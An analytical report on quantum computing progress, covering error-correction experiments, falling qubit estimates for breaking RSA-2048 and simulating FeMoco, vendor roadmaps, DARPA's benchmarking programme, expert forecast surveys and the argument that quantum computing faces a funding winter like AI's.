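When the physical error rate p is above the threshold p_thr, adding qubits makes the logical qubit worse. Below the threshold, each increase of two in the code distance d divides the logical error rate by a constant factor, Λ ≈ p_thr / p. The logical error rate therefore falls exponentially with distance, while the number of physical qubits, 2d² − 1, grows only quadratically. Simulations in *Fault-tolerant thresholds for quantum error correction with the surface code* (2013) put the threshold between about 0.5% and 1.1% per gate, depending on the assumptions.

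The benefit of adding qubits depends heavily on how far the hardware's error rate is below the threshold. Increasing the code distance from 3 to 13 raises the number of physical qubits per logical qubit from 17 to 337. This reduces the logical error rate 32-fold if the physical error rate p is half the threshold, and 100,000-fold if p is a tenth of the threshold.

### Experiments since 2024

Google demonstrated this suppression on Willow, a 105-qubit superconducting chip it announced in December 2024. Errors fell by a factor of 2.14 each time the distance rose by two. The distance-7 logical qubit used 101 physical qubits, failed in 0.143% of cycles and kept its information 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip.

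Willow's logical qubit stored information but did not calculate with it. Google estimated that a logical qubit with one error per million cycles would need a code distance of 27 and 1,457 physical qubits. Halving the physical error rate would reduce that logical qubit's error rate by a factor of about 10,000.

Google also ran a simpler code that guards against only one type of error, which let it test much larger distances. About once an hour, a burst of errors hit roughly 30 neighbouring qubits at once. These bursts kept the error rate from falling below about one in ten billion, and Google did not know what caused them. The formula assumes that errors are mostly independent, so a larger code can't be relied on to correct these bursts.

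The best error suppression so far comes from trapped ions. Quantinuum's Helios machine has 98 qubits, with typical two-qubit gate errors of about 0.08%, according to *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026). In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) used Helios to run colour codes, which are related to the surface code but make some logical operations easier, and measured Λ = 12. At distance 7, one logical qubit made of 73 physical qubits failed about five times per million cycles, nearly 300 times less often than Google's. That rate is based on only three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 cycles, so the true rate could easily be half or double that.

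However, Helios is much slower than Willow. The neural-network decoders took a few hundred microseconds per cycle, about ten times faster than the machine produced data, which implies that a Helios cycle takes several milliseconds, compared with 1.1 microseconds for Willow.

Lavasani and colleagues also tested operations between two logical qubits. At distance 5 they measured about seven errors per 100,000 operations, but Helios had too few qubits to repeat the test at distance 7. A different code on the same machine used qubits more efficiently. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) reports two logical qubits in 20 data qubits at distance 6, with errors 4.5 times lower than at distance 3.

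Neutral-atom machines have reached similar milestones. In 2025 a Harvard-led team used up to 448 atoms to run surface codes below the threshold. Tech Times' *Atom Computing Runs First Multi-Round Error Correction on Neutral-Atom Quantum Chip* (2026) reported that Atom Computing's logical errors also fell as it added qubits. Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits in 80 atoms, but its distance-2 code can only detect errors, not correct them, according to Ivezic's *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (2026).

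A machine that only detects errors has to discard any run in which it finds one, which becomes impractical for long calculations. If each step has a 1% chance of triggering a detection, about 90% of ten-step runs survive, but only about 0.004% of thousand-step runs do. Infleqtion's 30 logical qubits therefore can't be compared one for one with Quantinuum's single distance-7 qubit. Microsoft and the hardware company Qolab have proposed four conditions that a logical qubit should meet to count as scalable. *Scalable Logical Qubits* (Ivezic, 2026) applied these conditions to ten studies.

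### The falling cost of breaking RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is a common form of encryption that an attacker could break by factoring a 617-digit number. To estimate the machine required, researchers count the logical qubits and the most resource-intensive operations in Shor's algorithm, which are usually three-qubit Toffoli gates. They then choose a code distance large enough for the calculation to finish and add up the physical qubits.

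In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2048-bit RSA integer would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025) estimated under one million qubits and less than a week, with the same assumptions about the hardware, including an error rate of 0.1%. The reduction in qubits came from better algorithms and more compact storage. Between the two papers, the estimated number of physical qubits halved about every 17 months.

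Part of the saving came from using fewer logical qubits for a longer calculation. The 2019 design used 6,189 logical qubits and about 2.6 billion Toffoli gates for the main calculation, while Gidney's used 1,399 and 6.5 billion. He built on a 2024 method that needed even fewer logical qubits but two trillion gates, and cut the gate count about 300-fold.

The estimates fell further in 2026, mostly because researchers assumed different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) lowered the estimate to under 100,000 physical qubits by using error-correcting codes that pack many logical qubits into one block. These codes need connections between distant qubits, which are hard to make on a superconducting chip. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (Xue and Covey, 2026) instead divides the work among six linked atomic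 processors.

*Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain et al., 2026) reports the lowest qubit count, but that figure is easy to misread. With 26,000 atoms, the design could break P-256, an easier form of encryption than RSA-2048, in a few days. RSA-2048 would take 10 to 100 times longer. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (Sharma and Lau, 2026) lists factoring times of 25 and 110 years for two compact versions of the design.

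In October the French company Alice & Bob published an estimate for cat qubits, a superconducting design that strongly suppresses one of the two main types of error. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo et al., 2026) assumes that this type never occurs. Under a less favourable assumption, the number of qubits doubles to about 45,000.

Sharma and Lau's own circuits, from November, use fewer gates because several parts of the calculation share one table lookup. The reduction shows how much room for improvement remained on conventional hardware.

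| Estimate | Assumed hardware | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | Superconducting, surface code | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | Superconducting, surface code | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | Cat qubits, smallest version | About 23,000 | 3.1 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | Cat qubits, fast version | About 611,000 | 1.25 hours |
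| Sharma and Lau, 2026 | Superconducting, smaller machine | Just under 1 million | 2.7 days |
| Sharma and Lau, 2026 | Superconducting, larger machine | 3.2 million | 16 hours |

These estimates also show how reliable each logical qubit has to be. Gidney's calculation takes about 4.6 days, split into nine runs of about 44 billion one-microsecond cycles each. In each run, 1,399 logical qubits must survive every cycle. That gives about 6 × 10¹³ chances to fail, so the error rate per qubit per cycle has to be around 10⁻¹⁴. The rate on Helios is about 500 million times higher.

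If Λ stayed at 12, Helios-quality qubits would reach that level at distance 25, with 937 physical qubits for each logical one. Willow-quality qubits would need distance 75 and 11,249 physical qubits. Storing 1,399 logical qubits would then take about 1.3 million ions or 16 million superconducting qubits, not counting the parts of the machine that prepare the most resource-intensive gates. Even with one-millisecond cycles, the ion machine would take almost 13 years to finish the computation that Gidney's would finish in 4.6 days. Both projections also assume no error bursts like Google's hourly ones.

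### A chemistry problem that classical computers caught up with

Chemistry is a more commercial use than codebreaking. The usual test case is FeMoco, the cluster of iron, molybdenum and other atoms that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Chemists want to understand it because making ammonia for fertiliser takes a lot of energy. The benchmark is to calculate the lowest energy of a simplified model of FeMoco to within "chemical accuracy", the precision needed for predictions about reactions.

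Better algorithms also reduced the computing resources needed for this. An early method needed only 111 logical qubits but about 10¹⁵ T gates, another resource-intensive type of operation. By 2025, the best estimate was 1,137 logical qubits and 340 million T gates, according to *Efficient algorithms for quantum chemistry on modular quantum processors* (2025). Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues (2026), in *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits*, then estimated that 6,808 of Alice & Bob's cat qubits could run the smaller of two standard models in about a day. If the qubits were less perfect, about 12,000 would be needed.

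In January, Zhai, Li and colleagues had already used a classical computer to estimate the energy of the larger model (*Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, 2026). They noticed that FeMoco has many competing states, each fairly simple on its own, so they could rank the candidates with calculations that took little computing and study only the best ones closely. Their estimate relies on extrapolation and has no formal error bound. Still, Kroell and colleagues now treat FeMoco as a benchmark for comparing designs rather than a demonstration of quantum advantage.

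### Claims of quantum advantage

Better classical methods have weakened claims of quantum speedups before. In 2019 Google said its 53-qubit chip had taken 200 seconds to sample from random circuits, a task it estimated would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. IBM replied within days that a supercomputer could do it in 2.5 days. By 2022 a Chinese team had done an equivalent calculation in about 15 hours on 512 graphics processors.

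In July 2026, IBM also reported that it had worked with the University of Chicago to run a related sampling task on 70 logical qubits in about 15 minutes (IBM, 2026). The calculation included 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates, and the logical error rates were about ten times lower than the physical ones. Earlier sampling experiments had become impossible to verify as they grew harder. IBM's circuits have a structure that exposes errors, so the team could calculate a statistical lower limit on how accurately the machine had run them.

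This is stronger evidence than Google had in 2019, and the circuits are public, so anyone can try to simulate them classically. The claim still depends on comparison with known classical methods, and the samples have no known practical use. Simulating FeMoco would take about 700,000 times as many T gates as IBM ran.

### Extrapolating from the best count

A simple extrapolation assumes that the number of logical qubits doubles at a steady rate. If there are N₀ logical qubits in year Y₀, the number doubles every T years, and a calculation needs N, then the machine arrives in year

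Y = Y₀ + T × log₂(N / N₀)

Reaching Gidney's 1,399 logical qubits would take about 4.3 doublings from IBM's 70 in July 2026 (log₂(1,399 / 70)), or about 10.4 from Quantinuum's single distance-7 qubit in October 2026.

| Doubling time | Starting from 70 | Starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2028 | 2032 |
| 1 year | 2030 | 2037 |
| 18 months | 2033 | 2042 |
| 2 years | 2035 | 2047 |
| 3 years | 2039 | 2058 |

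Changing the doubling time from one year to two delays the date by four years in one column and by ten in the other. Changing the definition of a logical qubit shifts the date by about as much. The first column is too optimistic because IBM's qubits could not survive billions of cycles. The second may be too pessimistic, since a company that can make one good logical qubit may be able to copy it quickly.

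The record is too short to estimate a doubling time. Google had one distance-7 logical qubit in 2024 and Quantinuum had one in 2026, so the number of logical qubits shows no progress, even though the error rate was hundreds of times lower. Gate counts don't double steadily either. With Λ = 12, adding two to the distance allows a calculation about twelve times as long, so progress is likely to come in jumps when a company builds a machine with room for larger codes. The target also changes, because every time researchers halve the number of logical qubits required, the date comes forward by one doubling time.

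### Roadmaps and their record

Companies publish their own forecasts. The table compares some of their earlier targets with what followed.

| Company | Earlier target | Outcome | Later target |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 1,121 qubits in 2023 | Delivered in December 2023 | 200 logical qubits in 2029 |
| Quantinuum | 96-qubit Helios in 2025 | Launched in November 2025 with 98 | Fault-tolerant machine in 2029 |
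| IonQ | 64 "algorithmic qubits" in 2025 | Announced in September 2025 | 2 million physical qubits in 2030 |
| QuEra | 10 logical qubits in 2024, 30 in 2025, 100 in 2026 | Still pursuing early logical-qubit milestones in August 2026 | — |
| Google | Useful error-corrected machine by 2029 | Not yet due | — |

IBM, Quantinuum and IonQ met these targets on time, a better record than that of Gartner's 2018 estimate. But most of the targets were for numbers of physical qubits, and companies have changed what they count when a number stopped being useful. In 2022 IBM planned a system of more than 4,000 qubits for 2025, then switched to smaller chips with fewer errors. IonQ's algorithmic qubits measure how large a set of test programs a machine can run successfully. In 2020 IonQ promised 256 algorithmic qubits for 2026, but by August its target for that year was just over 256 physical qubits, according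 to S&P Global. QuEra set dates for logical qubits earlier than its rivals did, and appears to have missed them.

The next targets are much harder. S&P Global reported that IBM planned to finish 2026 with a chip that can run 7,500 gates, up from 5,000, and a complete module that combines a logical processor with quantum memory. Its 2029 machine is supposed to run 100 million gates. That 13,000-fold increase in three years is possible only if error correction works about as well at scale as the formula predicts. IBM then plans 2,000 logical qubits for 2033, which implies a doubling time of about 14 months after 2029.

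### DARPA's test

The US defence research agency DARPA is checking such plans independently. Its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative aims to find out whether any company can, by 2033, build a quantum computer whose results are worth more than they cost. Nearly 20 companies entered Stage A in 2025 and had to describe a plausible machine. In Stage B, DARPA examined their research plans for a year. In the final stage, Stage C, independent experts test the hardware, engineering and overall design, as IBM (2026) explained when it qualified.

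In October 2026 DARPA moved four companies to Stage C: Atom Computing (neutral atoms), IBM (superconducting circuits), IonQ (trapped ions) and Australia's Diraq (silicon). Atom Computing says it could receive up to $300 million from the stage (Stanciuc, 2026, *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*). Because the four use different hardware, a problem specific to one kind would not end the programme.

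A place in Stage C shows that specialists with access to confidential data found a company's design worth testing, but not that the machine will work by 2033. Companies can fail the test, so it is more informative than a position on a hype cycle.

### Demand, cost and competition

DARPA's definition of usefulness requires customers as well as hardware. The US Department of Energy has named eight scientific problems on which it will judge early fault-tolerant machines, but *Quantum Genesis Priority Applications* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the department published no benchmarks for them. DARPA will begin a series of workshops on applications before January 2027, according to *Department of War Announces $350 Million in Quantum Computing Initiatives* (2026). The application with the most precise resource estimates, breaking RSA encryption, becomes less valuable each year as organisations replace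 RSA. Google has set itself a 2029 deadline to replace it, so a codebreaking machine that arrives in 2035 might be useful mainly for reading old intercepted messages.

*The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (Koh, Gratsea and colleagues, 2026) calculates what quantum computing would have to cost to compete with ordinary computer clusters. It compares the two on seven molecular problems, assuming a future ion-trap machine priced at $7,000 an hour, the current price of reserving IonQ's 36-qubit machine. That assumption is generous to quantum computing, because the paper's FeMoco calculation needs about 16 million physical qubits.

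Even at that price, a quantum computer that met its engineering targets would cost more to use than classical computing for six of the seven problems. For one ruthenium catalyst, the quantum machine would have to cost about 11 cents an hour to break even. For the seventh problem, FeMoco, the quantum calculation would take 33 hours and cost about $232,000, while the classical one would cost between $24,000 and $401,000, depending on how Koh and colleagues extrapolated their results.

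Koh and colleagues also found that some published classical energies for an enzyme were wrong by up to 20 times chemical accuracy because the program had converged to the wrong state. A researcher could mistake such a failure for proof that a problem needs a quantum computer. A single failed attempt may therefore lead researchers to underestimate how much classical methods can improve.

AI is improving both classical chemistry calculations and quantum circuits. Koh and colleagues cite a classical calculation of FeMoco that used a neural network to represent the molecule's electrons and ran in under two hours on 1,280 supercomputer nodes. Sharma and Lau developed their quantum factoring circuits with a team of AI agents. They also describe work by Li and colleagues, who used a language model to guide a search for circuits and reduced the number of Toffoli gates needed to factor RSA-2048 to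 below one billion. If AI improves classical chemistry faster than it improves quantum circuits, quantum computers could become powerful on schedule but have fewer problems left to solve.

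## Expert forecasts and the argument that quantum computing will have a winter like AI's

Engineering measurements leave a range of dates several decades wide, so banks and government agencies deciding when to replace their encryption often turn to surveys in which experts assign probabilities to those dates.

### The survey of code-breaking forecasts

The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian body that studies risks to the financial industry, has published the best-known survey every year since 2019. It asks specialists how likely it is that, within 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years, someone will build a quantum computer able to factor a 2048-bit number in less than 24 hours. The latest edition, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, came out in March 2026 and surveyed 26 experts. Their average estimate was 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within fifteen. Mosca and Piani both work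 for evolutionQ, which specialises in protection against quantum codebreaking, so they have a commercial interest in the threat.

Each expert picks one of seven probability bands, such as 5–30% or 30–70%. The lower figure of each range is the average of the bottom ends of the chosen bands, and the upper figure is the average of the top ends. The gap between 28% and 49% therefore reflects the width of the bands. The experts disagree far more than that gap suggests. Seven of the 26 put the ten-year probability at 5% or less, and six put it above 70%.

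The table shows how the ten-year estimate has changed. It combines figures from the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2022* (2022), the summary of the 2024 edition by Mosca and Piani (2024), and Ivezic's review of the latest edition (2026).

| Edition | Experts | Probability within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 40 | 10–27% |
| 2023 | 37 | Up to 31% |
| 2024 | 32 | 19–34% |
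| 2025 | 26 | 28–49% |

Ivezic, who runs a quantum security consultancy, suspects that much of the last jump is noise, because a few people changing their answers can move the average of such a small panel. But an expert who switches from the 5–30% band to the 30–70% band raises the upper figure by only 1.5 percentage points, so the whole 15-point rise would take about ten such switches. Changes in who answered could matter more. If the panel had lost six of its most pessimistic members, the upper figure would have gone from 34% to about 41% without anyone changing their mind. The rise probably reflects some real increase in confidence, but how much is uncertain.

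The estimates have also changed with funding. Experts gave higher probabilities for the mid-2030s in the surveys of 2019 to 2021 than in the next two, and Mosca and Piani attribute the dip partly to tighter venture capital after the pandemic. Less funding does slow research, so the experts may have been right to lower their estimates. But this link to funding means that their forecasts are not fully independent of the enthusiasm that the hype cycle describes.

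Ivezic also objects that the survey was out of date when it was published, because several papers that sharply reduced the estimated number of qubits needed appeared after the experts had answered. He prefers to track engineering benchmarks, including his own. Benchmarks are easier to check, but predicting a date from them requires assuming a rate of progress, which is the judgement experts make in the survey. One respondent quoted in the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) found the probability hard to estimate because so few engineering efforts have overcome difficulties on this scale.

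### Forecasting platforms, models and companies

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, expect someone to factor one of the "RSA numbers" with Shor's algorithm in about 2034, according to BeInCrypto. These are a published list of factoring challenges, and the smallest has 100 digits, compared with 617 for RSA-2048. A quantum computer could therefore settle the Metaculus question years before one could decrypt anyone's messages. In January 2026, traders on Kalshi, a prediction market, put the probability of a useful quantum computer by 2030 at roughly 40%, though that figure depends heavily on how the market's rules define "useful".

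In May 2026, Project Eleven, a company that works on protecting blockchains from quantum computers, gave 2033 as its baseline for codebreaking. A month later, *Quantum Horizon* (2026) combined hardware trends, the falling number of qubits required, progress in fault tolerance and the expert surveys into a forecast centred in the 2040s. The hardware models and the surveys differed by about a decade, so the combined forecast has two peaks. *Quantum Horizon* reports both peaks, which is more informative than an average that might fall in a year near neither.

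### What prospective users expect

Potential buyers of quantum computers are more optimistic than the codebreaking experts, although they are answering a looser question. In a 2026 survey by 451 Research, part of S&P Global, 35.8% of IT leaders expected quantum computing to produce material business value in one to three years, and 27.5% in three to five. The same publication also reports that 67% expect it within three years. Both figures can be right only if another 31% expect value within a year or already see it, which is hard to believe when the technology has so few users.

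The IT leaders' most common reason for interest was long-term competitive advantage (52%), but 49% cited innovation leadership and brand positioning, and organisations that took up fuel cells for their image did not stick with them. More of the IT leaders named cost (42%) and lack of skills (34%) as obstacles than immature hardware (24%). If the engineering estimates are right, hardware is the main obstacle, because today's machines could not run the calculations that companies want even if staff had all the necessary training.

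QuEra, which makes neutral-atom computers, found a similar mixture of hope and caution in its 2026 survey, summarised in Digitalisation World's *Quantum Computing's transition to proof-led discipline*. Of the respondents, 43% expected quantum systems to surpass classical ones within five years, and another 37% within ten. But 55% considered their organisations at least somewhat prepared, down ten points from a year earlier. Nearly half expected their quantum budgets to stay the same in 2026, and 10% expected cuts. These results don't fit a trough, but a vendor's survey probably reaches people who are already interested in the technology.

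The research firm Forrester has also moved its forecast earlier since 2024. In *Practical Quantum Computing By 2030 Is Likely*, it now expects practical business uses by 2030.

Market-size forecasts put dollar figures on such expectations, often with false precision. KPMG cites one that puts the market at $19.44 billion by 2035, which is less than the $28 billion or so that Gartner expected customers to spend on generative AI models in 2026. S&P Global says the market will grow "by nearly 36% over the next five years", which could mean total growth of 36%, or about 6% a year, slower than many established industries, or growth of 36% every year, which would make the market more than four and a half times as large after five years. S&P Global also reports that D-Wave's bookings rose 2,000% in a year to more than $33 million in the first quarter of 2026, which means they had been under $2 million.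 One or two large orders could account for most of an increase from such a low base, so it would be unwise to extrapolate.

### Forecasts that have come due

In 2002 a panel of experts wrote a quantum computing roadmap for a US government research agency. Its goals for 2007 were to encode a logical qubit, correct its errors repeatedly and transfer its state to other qubits. Its goal for 2012 was to run a simple algorithm on several logical qubits, using about 50 physical qubits. The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov reviewed these goals in *State of the Art and Prospects for Quantum Computing* (Dyakonov, 2012). He thought a generous judge might call the first two 2007 goals partly achieved, but that the 2012 goal was "wildly off the mark". Google demonstrated in 2024 that a larger surface code reduces errors.

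Mosca (2015) estimated a one-in-seven chance that someone would break RSA-2048 by 2026, and a one-in-two chance by 2031. Nobody is close to doing so in December 2026, but that is only weak evidence against a forecast of one in seven. The 2031 estimate is more useful because it can be compared with that of Mosca's latest panel, which reaches even odds between about 2035 and 2040, depending on how one reads the bands. The date for even odds has slipped four to nine years over ten years, although the 2015 estimate was one person's and the latest is a panel average.

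In the autumn of 2018, MIT student Francisca Vasconcelos interviewed four of the university's quantum computing researchers. *Quantum Computing @ MIT* (Vasconcelos, 2020) reports that Isaac Chuang expected to run Shor's algorithm at full scale in roughly five to ten years. He assumed that each logical qubit would need between 7 and 49 additional qubits, far fewer than the surface code requires at today's error rates. The ten years end in 2028, and the companies building quantum computers don't promise such a machine by then in their roadmaps. Dirk Englund thought a general-purpose error-corrected computer was probably at least a decade away. William Oliver hoped to see error-corrected qubits outlast the individual qubits they were made of, which Google achieved six years later.

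Forecasts from people outside the field have been much less accurate. Inside Quantum Technology's *73% of Cybersecurity Professionals Expect Quantum Computing to Crack Today's Encryption* (2019) reported on a 2019 survey of 305 senior security professionals, 73% of whom expected quantum computers to crack current encryption within five years. The same article said that experts thought this was at least ten years away. Quantum computers had not cracked the encryption by 2024. Yet in 2026, 54% of American security practitioners expected them to do so within five years, according to BriefGlance's *Quantum Threat Looms as Cryptographic Readiness Lags*, which summarises a report by the security company Entrust.

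Commercial forecasts have been no more accurate. Harris reported in 2022 that 48% of UK companies surveyed by the consultancy EY expected quantum computing to play a role in their business by 2025. EY had surveyed a small number of innovative firms, and "play a role" could mean little more than discussing it. At the same conference, Tony Uttley of Quantinuum estimated that only 12 companies would use quantum computing in their daily operations that year. Four years later, McKinsey counted just over 300 organisations worldwide that were working with quantum companies, so EY's respondents were wrong on any ordinary reading of "play a role".

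The predicted dates have therefore tended to be too early, which is a reason to add some years to the current ones. But the forecasts above are a few published examples, not a systematic sample, so nobody can say with confidence how many.

### The argument for a quantum winter

Many people who expect a quantum winter reason from AI's history. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI researchers promised more than they could deliver.
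2. As a result, AI lost much of its funding.
3. Quantum computing researchers and companies are promising more than they can deliver.
4. Therefore quantum computing will lose much of its funding.

The first premise is well documented, but the second is only partly true, because an antiwar Congress, quarrels in Edinburgh and cheap workstations also contributed to AI's losses.

There is good evidence that the benefits of quantum computing have been exaggerated. *Making Sense of Quantum Technology* (2026) cites research by Soto-Sanfiel and colleagues showing that quantum scientists exaggerate the expected benefits of their work to win funding and interest. Das Sarma gave examples of such exaggeration in an MIT Technology Review article. He knew of no technical paper that convincingly showed an advantage for small quantum computers in trading or risk analysis, yet several investment banks had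 invested in them. He also found it baffling that companies promoted them for drug design, since calculating the structure of molecules is a tiny part of developing a drug. However, Das Sarma did not predict a winter. He said nobody knew when a real quantum computer would arrive, and called himself a big believer in the technology.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion still depends on a general rule that fields which promise too much lose their funding. Deep learning is so far a counterexample, because investment in it grew enormously even though its supporters promised self-driving cars much too early.

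Chuang's argument was better because he gave a mechanism. He told Vasconcelos that building a quantum computer is slow, while news, expectations and finance move fast. A typical venture capitalist wants a return in about five years, which sets a natural period for booms and busts. Chuang called such waves "almost inevitable". Oliver, who had a similar worry, looked up quantum computing on Gartner's curve during his interview, placed it near the top of the Innovation Trigger, and hoped the trough would not be too deep.

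Venture funding has already provided a partial test of the winter argument. According to McKinsey figures in the 2024 Global Risk Institute report, venture investment in quantum start-ups grew very rapidly in 2020 and 2021, rose by only about 1% in 2022 and fell substantially in 2023. The fall came too soon after the boom for investors with five-year horizons to have run out of patience. The report instead cites high interest rates and investors' new interest in generative AI. Alexandre Blais of the University of Sherbrooke told the institute that start-ups were finding it harder to raise capital, but that this was no "quantum winter" because academic funding had not fallen.

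Chuang's mechanism also assumes that investors have to wait for a working product. Investors who can sell their shares earlier do not have to wait, and IonQ's early investors could sell once the company had listed. Stock market listings could therefore postpone a bust for years, but they could also make it worse, because more people would own the shares when the bust came.

### Replies to the argument

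In *Mitigating the quantum hype* (2022), the French technology consultant Olivier Ezratty accepted that prolonged exaggeration could cause a winter. But after comparing quantum technology with earlier hypes, he judged its scientists and companies relatively sound. Hardware progress in the four years since has mostly supported that judgment. However, he was assessing the quality of the work, and sound research can still lose its funding, as good AI laboratories did.

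Englund did not expect a winter as dramatic as AI's, because quantum computing has several competing kinds of hardware. He thought some would fail and that the field might be stronger for it. This variety protects the field better against technical failure than against a loss of confidence, since investors disappointed by one kind of qubit may well sell their shares in companies working on any kind.

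Aram Harrow, the fourth MIT researcher, said that interest in the field had jumped while progress had been "steadily plodding along". If he is right, a fall in interest would mostly correct an earlier excess and would not necessarily mean that the research had gone wrong.

*Is Winter Coming?* (Winter, 2024), by the physicist Andreas Winter, satirizes the debate. It claims to prove that winter arrived long ago by citing dozens of unrelated papers by people named Winter, on subjects from breast milk to metal fatigue. It also offers a mock theorem that readers will accept any claim with enough references. The satire makes the fair criticism that predicting a winter means little without a date or a measure of severity, since downturns always come eventually. A testable version might say that total public and private funding will fall by half before 2030 and stay there for three years. The drop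 of 2023 would not have met that standard.

Dyakonov, a sceptic, wrote in 2012 that the story of quantum computing was nearing its end, noting that researchers were publishing about one paper a day and that growth was levelling off. The largest public programmes and nearly all of the private investment came later. He also took the error threshold to be between one in a million and one in 10,000 per operation. The surface code's threshold is close to one in 100, so the hardware can be at least a hundred times less precise than he thought necessary. His warning that the theory assumes errors are unrelated to each other has held up better, because Google's unexplained bursts of errors violate that assumption.

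Das Sarma's 2022 estimate that breaking RSA would take "many millions if not billions" of qubits is also out of date. By 2026, some designs needed fewer than 100,000, at least on paper. Sceptics have been wrong about whether the field would survive and how large a machine it would need, and enthusiasts have been wrong about when that machine would arrive.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

The analogy holds only to the extent that quantum computing shares the causes of AI's winters and recoveries. Five causes seem to have mattered most.

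Imperfect AI was often useful. XCON saved DEC millions of dollars although it could not learn, and neural networks read cheques long before they could do much else. An error-prone quantum computer has few comparable uses. Oliver pointed out that transistors and vacuum tubes also went into radios and amplifiers, so their makers had something to sell before computers became a big market. The only similar use he could think of for superconducting qubits was sensing. The analogy with AI fails here, and quantum computing is worse off, because the industry would have little revenue if investors withdrew. D-Wave's chief executive disagrees, and says his company's machines, which are specialised for optimisation, are already delivering value. In 2024, more than half of the experts who answered the Global Risk Institute's question on the subject saw at least an even chance of useful commercial applications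 within five years, or by 2029.

AI's recovery also depended on hardware built for other markets. Office computers and video games created a mass market for faster chips, which also benefited neural networks. Nobody mass-produces qubits for another purpose. Superconducting quantum computers need refrigerators that cool them to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, although they borrow manufacturing methods from ordinary chips. Chuang thought all large quantum computers would have to build on existing technology in this way. Still, if funding for quantum computing stopped, its hardware would probably not keep improving on its own the way AI's did, so a quantum winter could last longer than an AI winter.

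The comparison with Lisp machines holds better, since quantum computers also compete with general-purpose computers that keep improving. Harrow said the biggest challenge for quantum computing is how good classical computers are, and chemists using classical computers have since caught up on the FeMoco benchmark.

AI also benefited from having many applications. When translation disappointed, researchers could work on speech, images or medical diagnosis, and success in one area revived interest in the others. Quantum computing has fewer alternatives. Chuang complained in 2018 that there were really only two types of quantum algorithm, one descended from Shor's and the other from Lov Grover's search method, which gives a much smaller speedup. In 2024, an expert in the Global Risk Institute's survey called the "stubbornly small number" of useful algorithms the elephant in the room. Recovering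 by changing direction would therefore be harder for quantum computing than it was for AI.

Quantum computing clearly has better technical targets than early AI had. Yngve could not say in 1964 what knowledge machine translation lacked, whereas quantum engineers know roughly what error rate and how many operations a given calculation requires. They can therefore show funders real progress years before they have a product. In 2024, most of the experts surveyed wanted to see convincing error correction as the next proof of feasibility, and several companies have since demonstrated it. Clear targets also make failure harder to hide, but they would let funders see whether a machine was two years late or twenty, which Lighthill's readers could not do for AI.

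The analogy holds in part for funding sources. Quantum computing has many more backers than early AI had, but much of the public money has a military or security motive, as ARPA's did, and that motive may weaken. Klaus Mølmer of the University of Copenhagen told the Global Risk Institute that once organisations have replaced their vulnerable encryption, sponsors will have much less reason to pay for a code-breaking machine. Nicolas Menicucci of RMIT University expected government investment to grow for reasons of defence and cybersecurity. They may both be right if investment grows in one decade and falls in a later one.

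### How much one field's history can show

AI had two or three winters, depending on how one counts, but it is only one field, so its history is weak evidence that quantum computing will have one too. Suppose someone starts by treating every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely for the share of over-promising fields that lose their funding. After seeing one field lose its funding, they should expect the share to be about two-thirds, with a 95% range from 16% to 99%.

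Treating the three AI winters as separate cases would raise the estimate to 80%, with a range of 40% to 99%. But they involved the same field, and often the same sponsors and researchers, so they carry less information than three independent cases. Anyone who counts them separately would also have to count the boom since 2012, in which AI has not yet lost its funding over broken promises. Adding that fourth case returns the estimate to two-thirds. Gartner's charts, which cover many more technologies, suggest that about half enter the trough. A quantum winter at some point is therefore quite plausible, but AI's history adds little to the evidence from other technologies.

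AI's history offers little help in predicting when a quantum computing winter would start. Twelve years passed between the Georgetown demonstration and the ALPAC report. Expert systems went from boom to collapse within a decade, and the deep-learning boom has lasted fourteen years without a collapse. Private investment in quantum computing began to grow rapidly around 2018, so a winter starting in 2027 or 2033 would fit this record, as would no winter at all.
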